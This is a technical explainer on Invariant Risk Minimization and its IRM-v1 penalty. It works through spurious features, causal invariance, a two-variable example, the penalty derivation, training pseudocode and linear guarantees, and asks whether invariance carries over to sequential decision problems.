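# Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM-v1) and whether its invariance idea transfers to sequential decision problems

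## What problem is Invariant Risk Minimization meant to solve?

Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) trains machine-learning models on data from several sources, aiming for models that also work on data from sources absent from training. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method along with IRM-v1, a practical approximation that standard training software can optimize. The idea is to look for features of the input whose relation to the answer is the same in every source, and to predict from those alone. This idea comes from the statistics of cause and effect, and it has held up better than the method. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), David Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still defends invariance as a principle but concedes that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training was limited.

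### Cows on the beach

An image classifier trained to tell cows from camels can reach a low training error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones, because most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A classifier that does this will fail on a cow standing on a sandy beach.

Arjovsky and colleagues took this thought experiment from a real observation. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that a commercial image tagger recognized a cow in an Alpine pasture but missed one on a beach. Beery and colleagues then measured the effect using images from camera traps, the fixed, motion-triggered cameras that biologists use to count animals. Their classifier, trained at ten sites in the American Southwest, misidentified the animal in 19.06% of new images from those sites and 41.04% of images from nine other sites in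 the same region. Background cannot fully explain this difference, because when they cropped each image to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the ratio between them rose from about 2.2 to 2.4.

Newer models still show the problem to varying degrees. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) trained an adapted version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on African camera-trap images. Its accuracy was 84.77% on African data and 16.17% on American data, though the drop also reflects the different species on the two continents. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) found that some strong image encoders still get much of their information about an individual jaguar from the background. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), a study of 194 public models, concludes that increasing model size does not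 solve the problem on its own. By contrast, *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports a wildlife model with about 90% accuracy on datasets outside its training distribution and almost no variation between desert, savanna and woodland. That system finds the animal first and then classifies the cropped image, which removes much of the background.

An *environment* is one source or condition of data collection, such as a country or a camera site, with its own joint distribution of inputs $X$ and target $Y$. The *risk* $R^e(f)$ is the expected loss of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), pools all the data and minimizes the average loss. The cow problem might have two training environments, one in which 80% of the cow pictures show pasture and one in which 90% do. Pasture is a *spurious feature*, meaning that its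 relation to the label changes from one environment to another, while the relation between a cow's shape and the label "cow" does not. The difference between 80% and 90% is evidence that pasture is spurious, but standard practice discards it by shuffling all the pictures together before training.

Arjovsky and colleagues want low risk even in the worst environment the predictor might meet:

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f).$$

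OOD stands for *out of distribution*. The set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains the training environments and a much larger number of unseen ones. The choice to take the maximum is debatable. Arjovsky (2019), in the thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, grants that one very noisy environment can dominate the maximum and that an average would make sense if we knew how likely each future environment was, though we seldom do.

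### Why direct causes are a good bet

No method can do well in arbitrary new environments, so the new ones must be related to the old in some way. IRM takes this relation from causal modelling. A *structural equation* computes one variable from its direct causes and some random noise. A set of these equations, run in order, generates the data. An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged.

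If every environment arises from interventions on variables other than $Y$, the equation for $Y$ is the same in all of them. The distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes is then also the same, even when the distribution of those causes changes. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and traces the observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. The relation between $Y$ and its effects may change, because an intervention may alter the equation for an effect. The distribution of $Y$ given only some of its direct causes, or given indirect causes, can also change, as Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) show with a small example in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*.

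Bühlmann connects this to worst-case error. In a linear model, the causal coefficients are the ones that minimize the largest squared error across all environments that leave the equation for $Y$ intact, including those that perturb the inputs arbitrarily strongly. The simple version of the argument assumes that no hidden variable influences both $Y$ and its causes.

### One stable input and one tempting one

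Example 1 in the 2019 paper has two inputs and one number, $s$, that changes between environments:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{noise of variance } s$$
$$Y \leftarrow X_1 + \text{noise of variance } s$$
$$X_2 \leftarrow Y + \text{noise of variance } 1$$

All the noise is Gaussian with mean zero. $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it. Training data come from two environments, $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. The paper writes this variance as $\sigma(e)$, which can be mistaken for a standard deviation. In the unseen environments, the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$ can change in any way, and the noise in $Y$ can change within a finite range.

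Least-squares regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of $s/s = 1$ in both environments, because the covariance of $X_1$ and $Y$ and the variance of $X_1$ are both $s$. Regression on $X_2$ alone gives $2s/(2s+1)$, which is about 0.95 in the first environment and 0.98 in the second.

Regression on both inputs takes one more step. Given $X_1$, there are two noisy readings of $Y$: $X_1$ itself, which is off by noise of variance $s$, and $X_2$, which is off by noise of variance 1. The best linear rule weights each reading by the inverse of its noise variance, so

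$$\hat{Y} = \frac{1}{1+s}\,X_1 + \frac{s}{1+s}\,X_2 .$$

The coefficients change with the environment: they are about 0.09 and 0.91 for $s = 10$, and about 0.05 and 0.95 for $s = 20$. Nearly all the weight is on the effect because it predicts the target much better than the cause does in the training data.

The stable rule, $\hat{Y} = X_1$, therefore performs poorly in training. Its mean squared error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the two-input regressions have errors below 1. It outperforms them only in environments outside the training data. The table compares it with $\hat{Y} = 0.0625\,X_1 + 0.9375\,X_2$, the rule ERM finds when trained on equal amounts of data from both environments.

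| Environment | Squared error of the stable rule | Squared error of the ERM rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training, $s = 10$ | 10 | 0.92 |
| Training, $s = 20$ | 20 | 0.96 |
| New, $s = 0.1$ | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| New, $s = 10$, $X_2$ held at 0 | 10 | 18.8 |
| New, $s = 10$, $X_2$ held at 1,000,000 | 10 | about 880 billion |

Any rule that puts weight on $X_2$ has unbounded error over the full set of environments, because an intervention can shift $X_2$ arbitrarily far. A rule that uses only $X_1$ but with a coefficient other than 1 also has unbounded error, because an intervention can shift $X_1$ in the same way. The causal rule is therefore the only linear rule with a finite worst-case error. Whether it is the better choice depends on how much weight one gives to the environments in the bottom rows of the table. If every future environment has $s$ between 10 and 20 and no intervention on $X_2$, the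 ERM rule is better by a factor of ten or more.

### Four methods that miss the stable rule

**ERM** would still choose the rule in the table with infinite samples from both environments, so more data would not fix its failure here. Arjovsky points out that the cow problem is different. A cow's shape predicts the label perfectly and pasture only 80 or 90% of the time, so with unlimited data ERM ought to settle on shape. But real networks have limited data and enough parameters to memorize exceptions. Lopez-Paz suggests that they learn the easy landscape rule for most of the pictures and memorize the few cows on beaches, which gives zero training error but doesn't help with new beach pictures. According to the thesis, ERM is still essentially the best available choice if future environments come from the same random source as the training ones, average performance is the goal, and nothing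 else is known about the problem.

**Worst-case training over the known environments**, which seems closer to the goal, still only interpolates between those environments. It minimizes the largest training risk, $\max_e R^e(f) - r_e$, where the optional baseline $r_e$ keeps a noisy environment from dominating. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, its solution is also a stationary point of some weighted sum of the training risks. In Example 1 every variance and covariance is linear in $s$, so any weighted mix of the two environments has the same regression as a single environment with $s$ between 10 and 20. The weight on $X_2$ must therefore be between 0.91 and 0.95, a range that excludes the stable rule. The weight is 0.95 with no baselines, because $s = 20$ is the harder case, and 0.91 with the variance of $Y$ as the baseline.

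**Matching feature distributions** is a standard approach in domain adaptation, the field that carries models from one data source to another. It looks for a representation $\Phi(X)$ whose distribution is identical in all environments, then trains a classifier on top. Here $X_1$ fails this requirement because its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Every other linear feature also fails, because the variance of $aX_1 + bX_2$ is $s\,[(a+b)^2 + b^2] + b^2$, which is constant in $s$ only if $a$ and $b$ are both zero. Matching would therefore discard all the information. The same problem arises in the cow example whenever the share of cows differs between countries, because the distribution of a feature that detects cows must then differ too. According to the thesis, matching should work well in a variant of the example where the distribution of $X_1$ stays fixed, so the objection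 is to the method's assumption that feature distributions stay constant across environments. Beery and colleagues tried a method of this kind on their camera-trap data and saw no improvement over their baseline.

**Invariant causal prediction** (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, is IRM's direct ancestor. It runs Haavelmo's observation backwards, from stability to causes:

1. For each subset of the input variables, fit a regression of $Y$ on that subset.
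2. Test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals (the errors left over) are the same in all environments, and reject the subset if they are not.
3. Return only the variables that appear in every surviving subset.

If ICP's assumptions hold, the set it returns contains only direct causes, with a probability the user sets in advance (95%, say). One assumption is that the noise in $Y$ has the same distribution in every environment, which is false in Example 1. The residuals from the correct regression, on $X_1$, have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the test rejects the correct subset. With enough data, it rejects every other subset too. The original ICP then returns the empty set, whereas *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) returns all the variables. The result could be worse with a moderate sample. The residuals from the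 regression on $X_2$ have variances of about 0.96 and 0.98, which would be hard to distinguish with a thousand points per environment, so ICP might well keep the effect, $X_2$, and discard the cause, $X_1$.

ICP has two further drawbacks for a problem like the cows. First, the number of subsets to test doubles with each added variable, although Peters and colleagues describe ways to screen variables first and to stop early. Second, the candidates must already be meaningful variables. No fixed subset of pixels has a stable relation to "cow", because the cow stands in a different place in each picture.

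IRM addresses both difficulties by learning a representation instead of selecting variables, and by requiring only that one classifier on top of that representation be optimal in every training environment. For squared error, this means that the average of $Y$ given the features must match across environments, while the noise around that average may differ. In Example 1, $X_1$ meets this requirement, but so does a representation that ignores the input, because the best constant prediction is zero in both environments. Invariance alone is therefore too weak, so IRM combines it with low training risk.

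### When outputs become actions

In the problems described so far, the next input does not depend on what the model predicted. Many systems instead choose actions in sequence. At each step such a system, called an *agent*, receives an *observation*, which is what it can sense of its situation, and picks an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions or to probabilities of actions. Actions lead to rewards, and the *return* is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards discounted. The usual mathematical model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the distribution of the reward and the next state. The 2019 paper ends with an imagined café conversation in which a student wonders whether episodes of reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, could serve as environments for learning robust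 policies. The student does not pursue the idea. Unlike a model that classifies cow photographs, an agent can change its later inputs through its own errors. For example, a drone that flies toward whatever it classifies as a cow will spend its flight over pasture if it mistakes pasture for cows, and most of its images will then show pasture. Peters and colleagues had already left open how far their approach extends to systems with general feedback. Does the invariance idea still hold when a model's outputs change its later inputs?

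## How does the two-level objective become the IRM-v1 penalty?

Arjovsky and colleagues write the IRM objective as a constrained minimization over the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$. The representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and the classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction, in regression as well as classification:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

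A combination $w \circ \Phi$ that meets the constraint is an *invariant predictor* across those environments. Each constraint is hard to enforce because it is itself an optimization problem. Checking one candidate $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifiers on top of it in each environment, then seeing whether the environments have one in common. Gradient descent changes $\Phi$ thousands of times, so it would have to repeat the check each time and also compute how the best classifiers shift when $\Phi$ changes slightly. Pooling the environments doesn't help. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) points out that the inner problem requires one $w$ to minimize the risk in all environments simultaneously, whereas ordinary training only minimizes the total risk across them.

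### What the constraint means for the data

For the two most common losses, the constraint has a simple statistical meaning. If $w$ can be any function, its output can be set separately for each feature value $h$. Under squared error, the best output is the average of $Y$ among inputs with that feature value, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h]$.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is also minimized by predicting $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h]$. If the label is 0 or 1 and a fraction $p$ of the inputs with feature value $h$ have label 1, this expectation is $p$. Predicting probability $q$ gives an average loss of $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, whose derivative with respect to $q$ is zero at $q = p$.

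One classifier can therefore be optimal in two environments $e$ and $e'$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}^{e}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h] = \mathbb{E}^{e'}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h]$$

for every $h$ that occurs in both. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, give a full proof.

In the cow example, suppose that cows and camels are equally common. In one country 80% of cows and 20% of camels stand on pasture, and in another 90% of cows and 10% of camels do. If $\Phi$ encodes only whether the picture shows pasture, the chance that a pasture picture contains a cow is 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. No single $w$ is optimal in both, so this $\Phi$ violates IRM's constraint. A feature that reliably detects the shape of a cow satisfies it, because the chance that a picture with that shape contains a cow is 1 in both countries.

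The condition applies only to feature values that occur in more than one environment. If a value of $h$ occurs in just one, $w$ can output whatever fits that environment best at that value. A representation that gives each environment its own set of feature values therefore satisfies the constraint trivially, however much it relies on the background.

### Turning the constraint into a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues replace the hard constraint with a penalty $\mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$ that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$. Training then minimizes

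$$\sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e),$$

where $\lambda \geq 0$ sets how much invariance counts relative to training error. The penalty has to vary smoothly with $\Phi$, or gradient descent cannot use it.

They work out the penalty for least-squares regression, with $w$ a vector of coefficients on the features. The best coefficients in environment $e$ are

$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X)\Phi(X)^\top\big]^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X)\,Y\big],$$

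with both averages taken over that environment. An obvious penalty is the squared distance $\lVert w - w^e_\Phi \rVert^2$ between the classifier in use and the best one.

This choice fails on Example 1, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$, $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, and the noise variance $s$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Let the features be $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and let $w = (1, 0)$, so that the prediction is always $X_1$. The number $c$ controls how much of the spurious variable the representation lets through, and the right value is zero. When $c$ is not zero, the best regression on the two features is $\left(\frac{1}{1+s},\ \frac{s}{(1+s)\,c}\right)$, since shrinking a feature makes the regression enlarge its coefficient to compensate. The squared distance from $(1, 0)$ is

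$$\left(\frac{s}{1+s}\right)^2 \left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

For $s = 10$, this distance is about 83 at $c = 0.1$ and over 8,000 at $c = 0.01$. At exactly $c = 0$, the second feature disappears, $(1, 0)$ becomes optimal, and the distance drops to zero. The penalty would therefore rise without limit as gradient descent approached the right answer. The penalty also falls as $c$ grows, so minimizing it favors letting more of $X_2$ through. Arjovsky and colleagues describe it as approaching zero for large $c$, although in this example it levels off at about 0.83. They found that heavily regularizing the inner regression did not fix the problem.

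The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, and the remedy is to avoid it. The best coefficients satisfy the *normal equations*, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, and the new penalty measures how badly $w$ violates them:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \Big\lVert \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X)\Phi(X)^\top\big]\, w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(X)\,Y\big] \Big\rVert^2 .$$

For the same features and the same $w$, the first term is $(s, cs)$ and the second is $(s, 2cs)$, so the penalty is $c^2 s^2$, which is smooth in $c$ and has its minimum at $c = 0$. The vector inside the norm is half the gradient of the squared-error risk with respect to $w$. Squared error is convex in $w$, so the penalty is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal.

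### Why one fixed number can stand in for the classifier

If training can adjust both $\Phi$ and $w$, it can still make the new penalty arbitrarily small without changing the predictor. Multiplying all the features by a small number $\gamma$ and dividing $w$ by $\gamma$ leaves the predictions and the risk unchanged, but multiplies $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ by $\gamma^2$.

Fixing $w$ closes the loophole. In principle, this loses no generality, because we can replace any nonzero $w$ with any other nonzero vector and keep the same predictions by applying an invertible transformation to the features $\Phi$. We then look for a representation on which the fixed vector $\tilde w$ is optimal in every environment. We could even choose $\tilde w = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$, which ignores every feature except the first. This seems paradoxical, because it implies that a representation with only one useful feature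 is enough.

For linear predictors it can, by Theorem 4 of the 2019 paper. Let $v$ be the coefficients of a linear predictor $v \cdot x$, and let the risks $R^e(v)$ be convex and differentiable. The theorem covers representations that are matrices, so that $v = \Phi^\top w$. It holds that $v$ is an invariant predictor for some choice of $\Phi$ and $w$ if and only if

$$v \cdot \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every environment } e.$$

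The proof is short in both directions:

1. Suppose $w$ is optimal on $\Phi$ in every environment. The gradient of the risk with respect to $w$, which is $\Phi\,\nabla R^e(v)$, must then be zero. Multiplying it by $w^\top$ gives $v \cdot \nabla R^e(v) = 0$.
2. Suppose instead that $v \cdot \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ everywhere. Use the prediction $v \cdot x$ itself as the only feature, and set $w = 1$. The derivative of the risk with respect to $w$ is $v \cdot \nabla R^e(v)$, which is zero, so $w = 1$ is optimal.

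Only the last step needs convexity. Any differentiable function has zero gradient at an interior minimum, but a zero gradient guarantees a minimum only if the function is convex. Here, the risk must be convex in $w$ with $\Phi$ held fixed. This is true for squared error and cross-entropy even when $\Phi$ is a deep network, because the output $w\,\Phi(x)$ is linear in $w$. The objective is still not convex in the network's own parameters, so the result of training can depend on their initial values.

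Step 2 uses one feature, but any matrix $\Phi$ works if the directions it discards include all the gradients $\nabla R^e(v)$ and are all perpendicular to $v$. The same predictor may therefore have representations with one feature or many. The number of features affects guarantees about new environments, but not whether $v$ is invariant in the training environments.

The last step extends the penalty beyond least squares. With a single feature and $w = 1.0$, the normal-equation penalty is the squared derivative of the risk with respect to $w$, up to a constant factor, and that derivative exists for any differentiable loss. This gives IRM-v1:

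$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\rVert^2 \right].$$

$\Phi$ is now the entire predictor, and $w$ is a fixed "dummy" scalar. If $\Phi$ has several outputs, such as one score per class, $w$ multiplies all of them.

If the derivative is positive, scaling all the model's outputs down slightly would lower the risk in that environment, and if it is negative, scaling them up would. The penalty is zero when no small rescaling would lower the risk in any environment. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) writes the condition for a general loss $\ell$ and output $o = \Phi(x)$ as $\mathbb{E}^e\big[\frac{\partial \ell(o, y)}{\partial o} \cdot o\big] = 0$. For squared error, this means that the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the predictions if both average zero, as in Example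 1. For a two-class problem with cross-entropy, the error is the predicted probability minus the label, and the product of the error and the model's raw score must average zero.

This is a weaker requirement than the original constraint, which controls the average error at every feature value separately. Kamath and colleagues state that, for squared and logistic loss and with $\Phi$ free to be nonlinear, a linear $w$ with many components admits the same predictors as a scalar $w$. These include every predictor that satisfies the full constraint, because if $w$ is the best of all functions of the features, no rescaled version of $w$ can beat it. However, some predictors that are not invariant also have zero penalty. For instance, a model that always outputs zero has zero penalty even when the average of $Y$ differs from zero, although the risk term would normally rule it out.

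### Example 1 by hand

*From Objectives to What Models Learn*, a 2026 paper on the theory of invariant learning, expands the IRM-v1 penalty for a single feature with weight $\beta$. If the loss is half the squared error and both the feature and $Y$ have mean zero, the derivative in environment $e$ is $-c_e\beta + q_e\beta^2$, where $c_e$ is the covariance of the feature with $Y$ and $q_e$ is the feature's variance. The derivative is zero at $\beta = 0$ and at $\beta = c_e/q_e$, the environment's own regression coefficient. For $X_1$ this coefficient is 1 in both environments, so $\beta = 1$ has zero penalty. For $X_2$ it differs between environments, so only $\beta = 0$ has zero penalty in both.

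Now let the predictor use both inputs, $f = aX_1 + bX_2$. The derivative of its squared error with respect to the dummy $w$ at $w = 1$ is $2\,(\mathbb{E}[f^2] - \mathbb{E}[fY])$. The structural equations give

$$\mathbb{E}[f^2] = s\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2) + b^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[fY] = s\,(a + 2b).$$

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by $s$ leaves

$$a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b + \frac{b^2}{s} = 0 .$$

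In a single environment, this equation describes an ellipse in the plane of $a$ and $b$. The ellipse passes through both the stable rule $(1, 0)$ and the environment's own two-input regression, which puts more than 90% of the weight on the effect, so one environment is not enough to distinguish the two.

The second environment narrows the solutions to two. The two equations differ only in the last term, so subtracting the one for $s = 20$ from the one for $s = 10$ gives $b^2\left(\frac{1}{10} - \frac{1}{20}\right) = 0$, and hence $b = 0$. This leaves $a^2 - a = 0$, so $a$ is either 0 or 1. The risk term is lower for $a = 1$, because predicting zero has a squared error of 20 in one environment and 40 in the other, against 10 and 20 for $\hat Y = X_1$. IRM-v1 therefore selects the stable rule when its penalty must be exactly zero, and none of the four earlier methods reliably finds that rule.

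The same formula shows what the penalty adds to ordinary training. At the ERM rule, $\hat Y = 0.0625\,X_1 + 0.9375\,X_2$, the derivatives are $+0.59$ for $s = 10$ and $-0.59$ for $s = 20$. Scaling the predictions down would therefore reduce the risk in the first environment, and scaling them up would reduce it in the second. These derivatives cancel in ERM's total risk, but IRM-v1 squares them before adding, so both increase the penalty.

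In practice, $\lambda$ is finite and the penalty is only approximately zero. Minimizing the full objective numerically for this example shows how much that matters:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Total training risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 23.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.026 | 28.5 |
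| Limit $\lambda \to \infty$ | 1 | 0 | 30 |

For large $\lambda$, the weight on the effect shrinks only as $\lambda^{-1/3}$, because the two ellipses touch at $(1, 0)$ without crossing, and their shared tangent points in the direction of $b$. A predictor can move a little way along this tangent while almost satisfying both equations, so the penalty grows only as $b^4$. The earlier parabola, $c^2s^2$, was steeper because the vector $(1, 0)$ made the penalty depend on a second feature, whereas the scalar version has just one.

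A small leftover weight can still cause large errors if interventions can be arbitrarily large. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$ and $X_2$ held at 1,000,000, the squared error is about 13 billion, compared with 880 billion for the ERM rule and 10 for the stable rule. Arjovsky and colleagues claim convergence to a solution of the linear IRM problem only as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

### The training procedure

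The pseudocode below combines the mini-batch penalty from the 2019 paper with the schedule from its released image-classification code.

```
for each training step t:
    risk = 0
    penalty = 0
    for each training environment e:
        draw two separate mini-batches, A and B, from e
        w = 1.0                        # dummy scalar, never updated
        loss_A = average loss of w * Phi(x) on A
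        loss_B = average loss of w * Phi(x) on B
        g_A = derivative of loss_A with respect to w
        g_B = derivative of loss_B with respect to w
        risk    = risk + (loss_A + loss_B) / 2
        penalty = penalty + g_A * g_B
    lam = 1 if t < switch_step else lam_max
    objective = (risk + lam * penalty) / lam
    update the parameters of Phi by one gradient step on objective
```

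The dummy $w$ is used only to take a derivative. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, a 2026 study of IRM in text classification, explains that $w$ is not trained and that the gradient of the penalty flows through $\Phi$ instead. The software must therefore differentiate twice, first with respect to $w$ and then with respect to the parameters of $\Phi$. This adds little computation because $w$ is a single number. For squared error, the software can skip the first differentiation and compute $g$ directly as the average of $2\,(\Phi(x) - y)\,\Phi(x)$.

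IRM-v1 uses two mini-batches to estimate its penalty without bias. The penalty is the square of an average gradient, and squaring a single noisy estimate of that average gives a result that is too large in expectation by the variance of the estimate. The product of two independent estimates has the right expectation, although it can be negative on any one step.

The excess can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two predictors. In Example 1, the true penalties, summed over both environments, are 0 for the stable rule and 0.69 for the ERM rule. With 100 examples per environment, squaring a single estimate would give about 20 for the stable rule and 2.9 for the ERM rule on average. The stable rule's average is higher because its larger errors make its gradients noisier. It would fall below the ERM rule's average only with more than about 2,600 examples per environment.

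The paper's formula and its sample code differ slightly. The formula multiplies the gradients of paired examples and adds up the products, which on average gives the squared gradient times the batch size. The code splits each environment's examples into even and odd positions, averages the gradient over each half, and multiplies the two averages. This is less noisy and needs no correction for batch size. The released image-classification code uses neither method. It squares the average gradient over all 25,000 training images in an environment, and the excess from squaring is much smaller with that many images.

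**How large should $\lambda$ be, and when?** The paper's minimal example has no schedule. It multiplies the risk by 0.00001 and the penalty by 1 from the start, which is equivalent to $\lambda = 100{,}000$. The image code keeps $\lambda$ at 1 for the first 100 steps by default, then raises it to 10,000 and divides the whole objective by $\lambda$ to keep the gradients at a reasonable size. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reimplementation whose developer had trouble getting stable training, incorrectly describes the early weight as zero. But the developer seems right that its purpose is to make training begin more or less as ERM.

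Example 1 suggests a reason. Near $a = b = 0$, where a new model's outputs may lie, raising $a + 2b$ from zero to a small $\varepsilon$ lowers the total risk by about $60\varepsilon$ and raises the penalty term by about $2000\,\lambda\,\varepsilon^2$. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the added penalty exceeds the reduction in risk once $\varepsilon$ is above $3 \times 10^{-6}$. A heavy penalty from the first step can therefore keep a model close to the useless zero predictor for a long time. Starting with a light penalty lets the model learn some predictive features first.

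The jump in $\lambda$ can also make the first optimizer steps after it badly sized. Optimizers such as Adam adapt their step sizes to recent gradients, and the gradients change abruptly when $\lambda$ does.

A value of $\lambda$ that suits one problem may not suit another. With squared error, measuring all the variables in units ten times smaller multiplies the risk by 100 and the penalty by 10,000, so $\lambda$ must be divided by 100 to keep the same balance. A different problem arises when a model fits its training data almost perfectly. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that, if the gradient changes at a bounded rate, a low enough training risk guarantees a small penalty, whichever features the model uses.

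Choosing $\lambda$ by error on held-out data from the training environments would not work in Example 1 either, because ERM has the lowest error there. For their synthetic regressions, Arjovsky and colleagues trained on two environments and chose $\lambda$ by the error in a third. This requires labelled data from at least one more environment, and the chosen $\lambda$ depends on how that environment differs from the other two.

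## When does invariance across training environments extend to new ones?

Solving the IRM objective exactly, with unlimited data from every training environment, guarantees invariance only across those environments. Arjovsky and colleagues regard whether the solution is also invariant in new environments as the hard part of the theory, and they answer this question only for linear data.

### A guarantee for linear data

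Theorem 9 of the 2019 paper assumes that every environment follows the same linear model:

$$Y = \gamma \cdot Z_1 + \epsilon, \qquad X = S\,(Z_1, Z_2).$$

$Z_1$ contains the variables with a stable relation to the target. The noise $\epsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$, but it may be correlated with $Z_2$, which can include effects of $Y$. The learner observes only $X$, a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ from which some linear map can recover $Z_1$. The values of $\gamma$ and $S$ are the same in every environment, but the distributions of $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and $\epsilon$ may change. The theorem does not require Gaussian data, a causal graph or a particular kind of intervention.

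The argument fits in a few lines. Let $d$ be the number of inputs, $v^*$ the coefficients on $X$ that reproduce $\gamma \cdot Z_1$, and $v$ the coefficients of the learned predictor. If $w$ is optimal on $\Phi$ in environment $e$, the normal equations give $\Phi\,(\mathbb{E}^e[XX^\top]\,v - \mathbb{E}^e[XY]) = 0$. Substituting $Y = v^* \cdot X + \epsilon$ and writing $u = v - v^*$ for the error in the coefficients turns this into

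$$\Phi\,\big(\mathbb{E}^e[XX^\top]\,u - \mathbb{E}^e[X\epsilon]\big) = 0 \quad \text{for every training environment } e.$$

A matrix $\Phi$ of rank $r$ sends only a $(d-r)$-dimensional space of vectors to zero, so the vectors in parentheses must all lie in that space. The environments are in *linear general position* if, for every nonzero $u$, these vectors span more than $d - r$ dimensions. The vectors then cannot all lie in the space that $\Phi$ sends to zero, so $u$ must be zero and the learned predictor must be the stable one. This condition means that the environments differ in enough directions that no wrong predictor can look optimal in all of them. Two random halves of one dataset would not meet it because they have the same distribution.

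The theorem requires more than $d - r + d/r$ environments, a threshold that comes from counting equations and unknowns. With $m$ environments, the vectors form a $d \times m$ matrix, which has rank $d - r$ or less only if its entries satisfy $r\,(m - d + r)$ independent equations. The unknowns are the $d$ entries of the error $u$. When $r\,(m - d + r) > d$, or equivalently $m > d - r + d/r$, there are more equations than unknowns, so a solution exists only by coincidence. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that these exceptions have measure zero, so covariance matrices picked at random would almost never be among them.

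With 20 inputs, a rank-1 representation requires at least 40 environments and a rank-10 representation at least 13. With 10,000 inputs, about the number of pixels in a small grayscale image, a rank-100 representation requires more than 10,000 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call these counts pessimistic, and two environments were often enough in their experiments.

Example 1, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, shows how the condition can fail and why the failure may not matter. With two inputs, a rank-1 representation requires at least four environments, but no number is enough if they differ only in the noise variance $s$. The covariance of $Y$ with $X_1$ is $s$ and with $X_2$ is $2s$, so the feature $2X_1 - X_2$ is uncorrelated with $Y$ in every environment. The best linear classifier on that feature is therefore always zero, which makes the feature invariant in training.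 If an intervention then holds $X_2$ at 0, the feature becomes $2X_1$ and predicts $Y$ well, so the invariance does not extend to the new environment. IRM still finds the stable rule because its risk term penalizes the zero predictor.

Real environments may also be exceptions of this kind. *Sample Complexity of Causal Identification with Temporal Heterogeneity* (2026) notes that assumptions of sufficient variety are often too strong because real environments may shift in correlated ways or along only a few dimensions. A hundred hospitals that differ mainly in their patients' ages may provide little more information than two.

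### One environment more than the number of unstable features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that Theorem 9 does not tie the rank of $\Phi$ to the objective, so we do not know which count applies to the solution that IRM finds. It also leaves open what happens with too few environments. They analyze classification in a model where both answers are available:

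1. Draw a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, with fixed probabilities.
2. Draw *invariant features* $z_c$ from a Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$, the same in every environment.
3. Draw $d_e$ *environmental features* $z_e$ from a Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, which depend on the environment.
4. Show the learner $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ never maps two different sets of features to the same observation.

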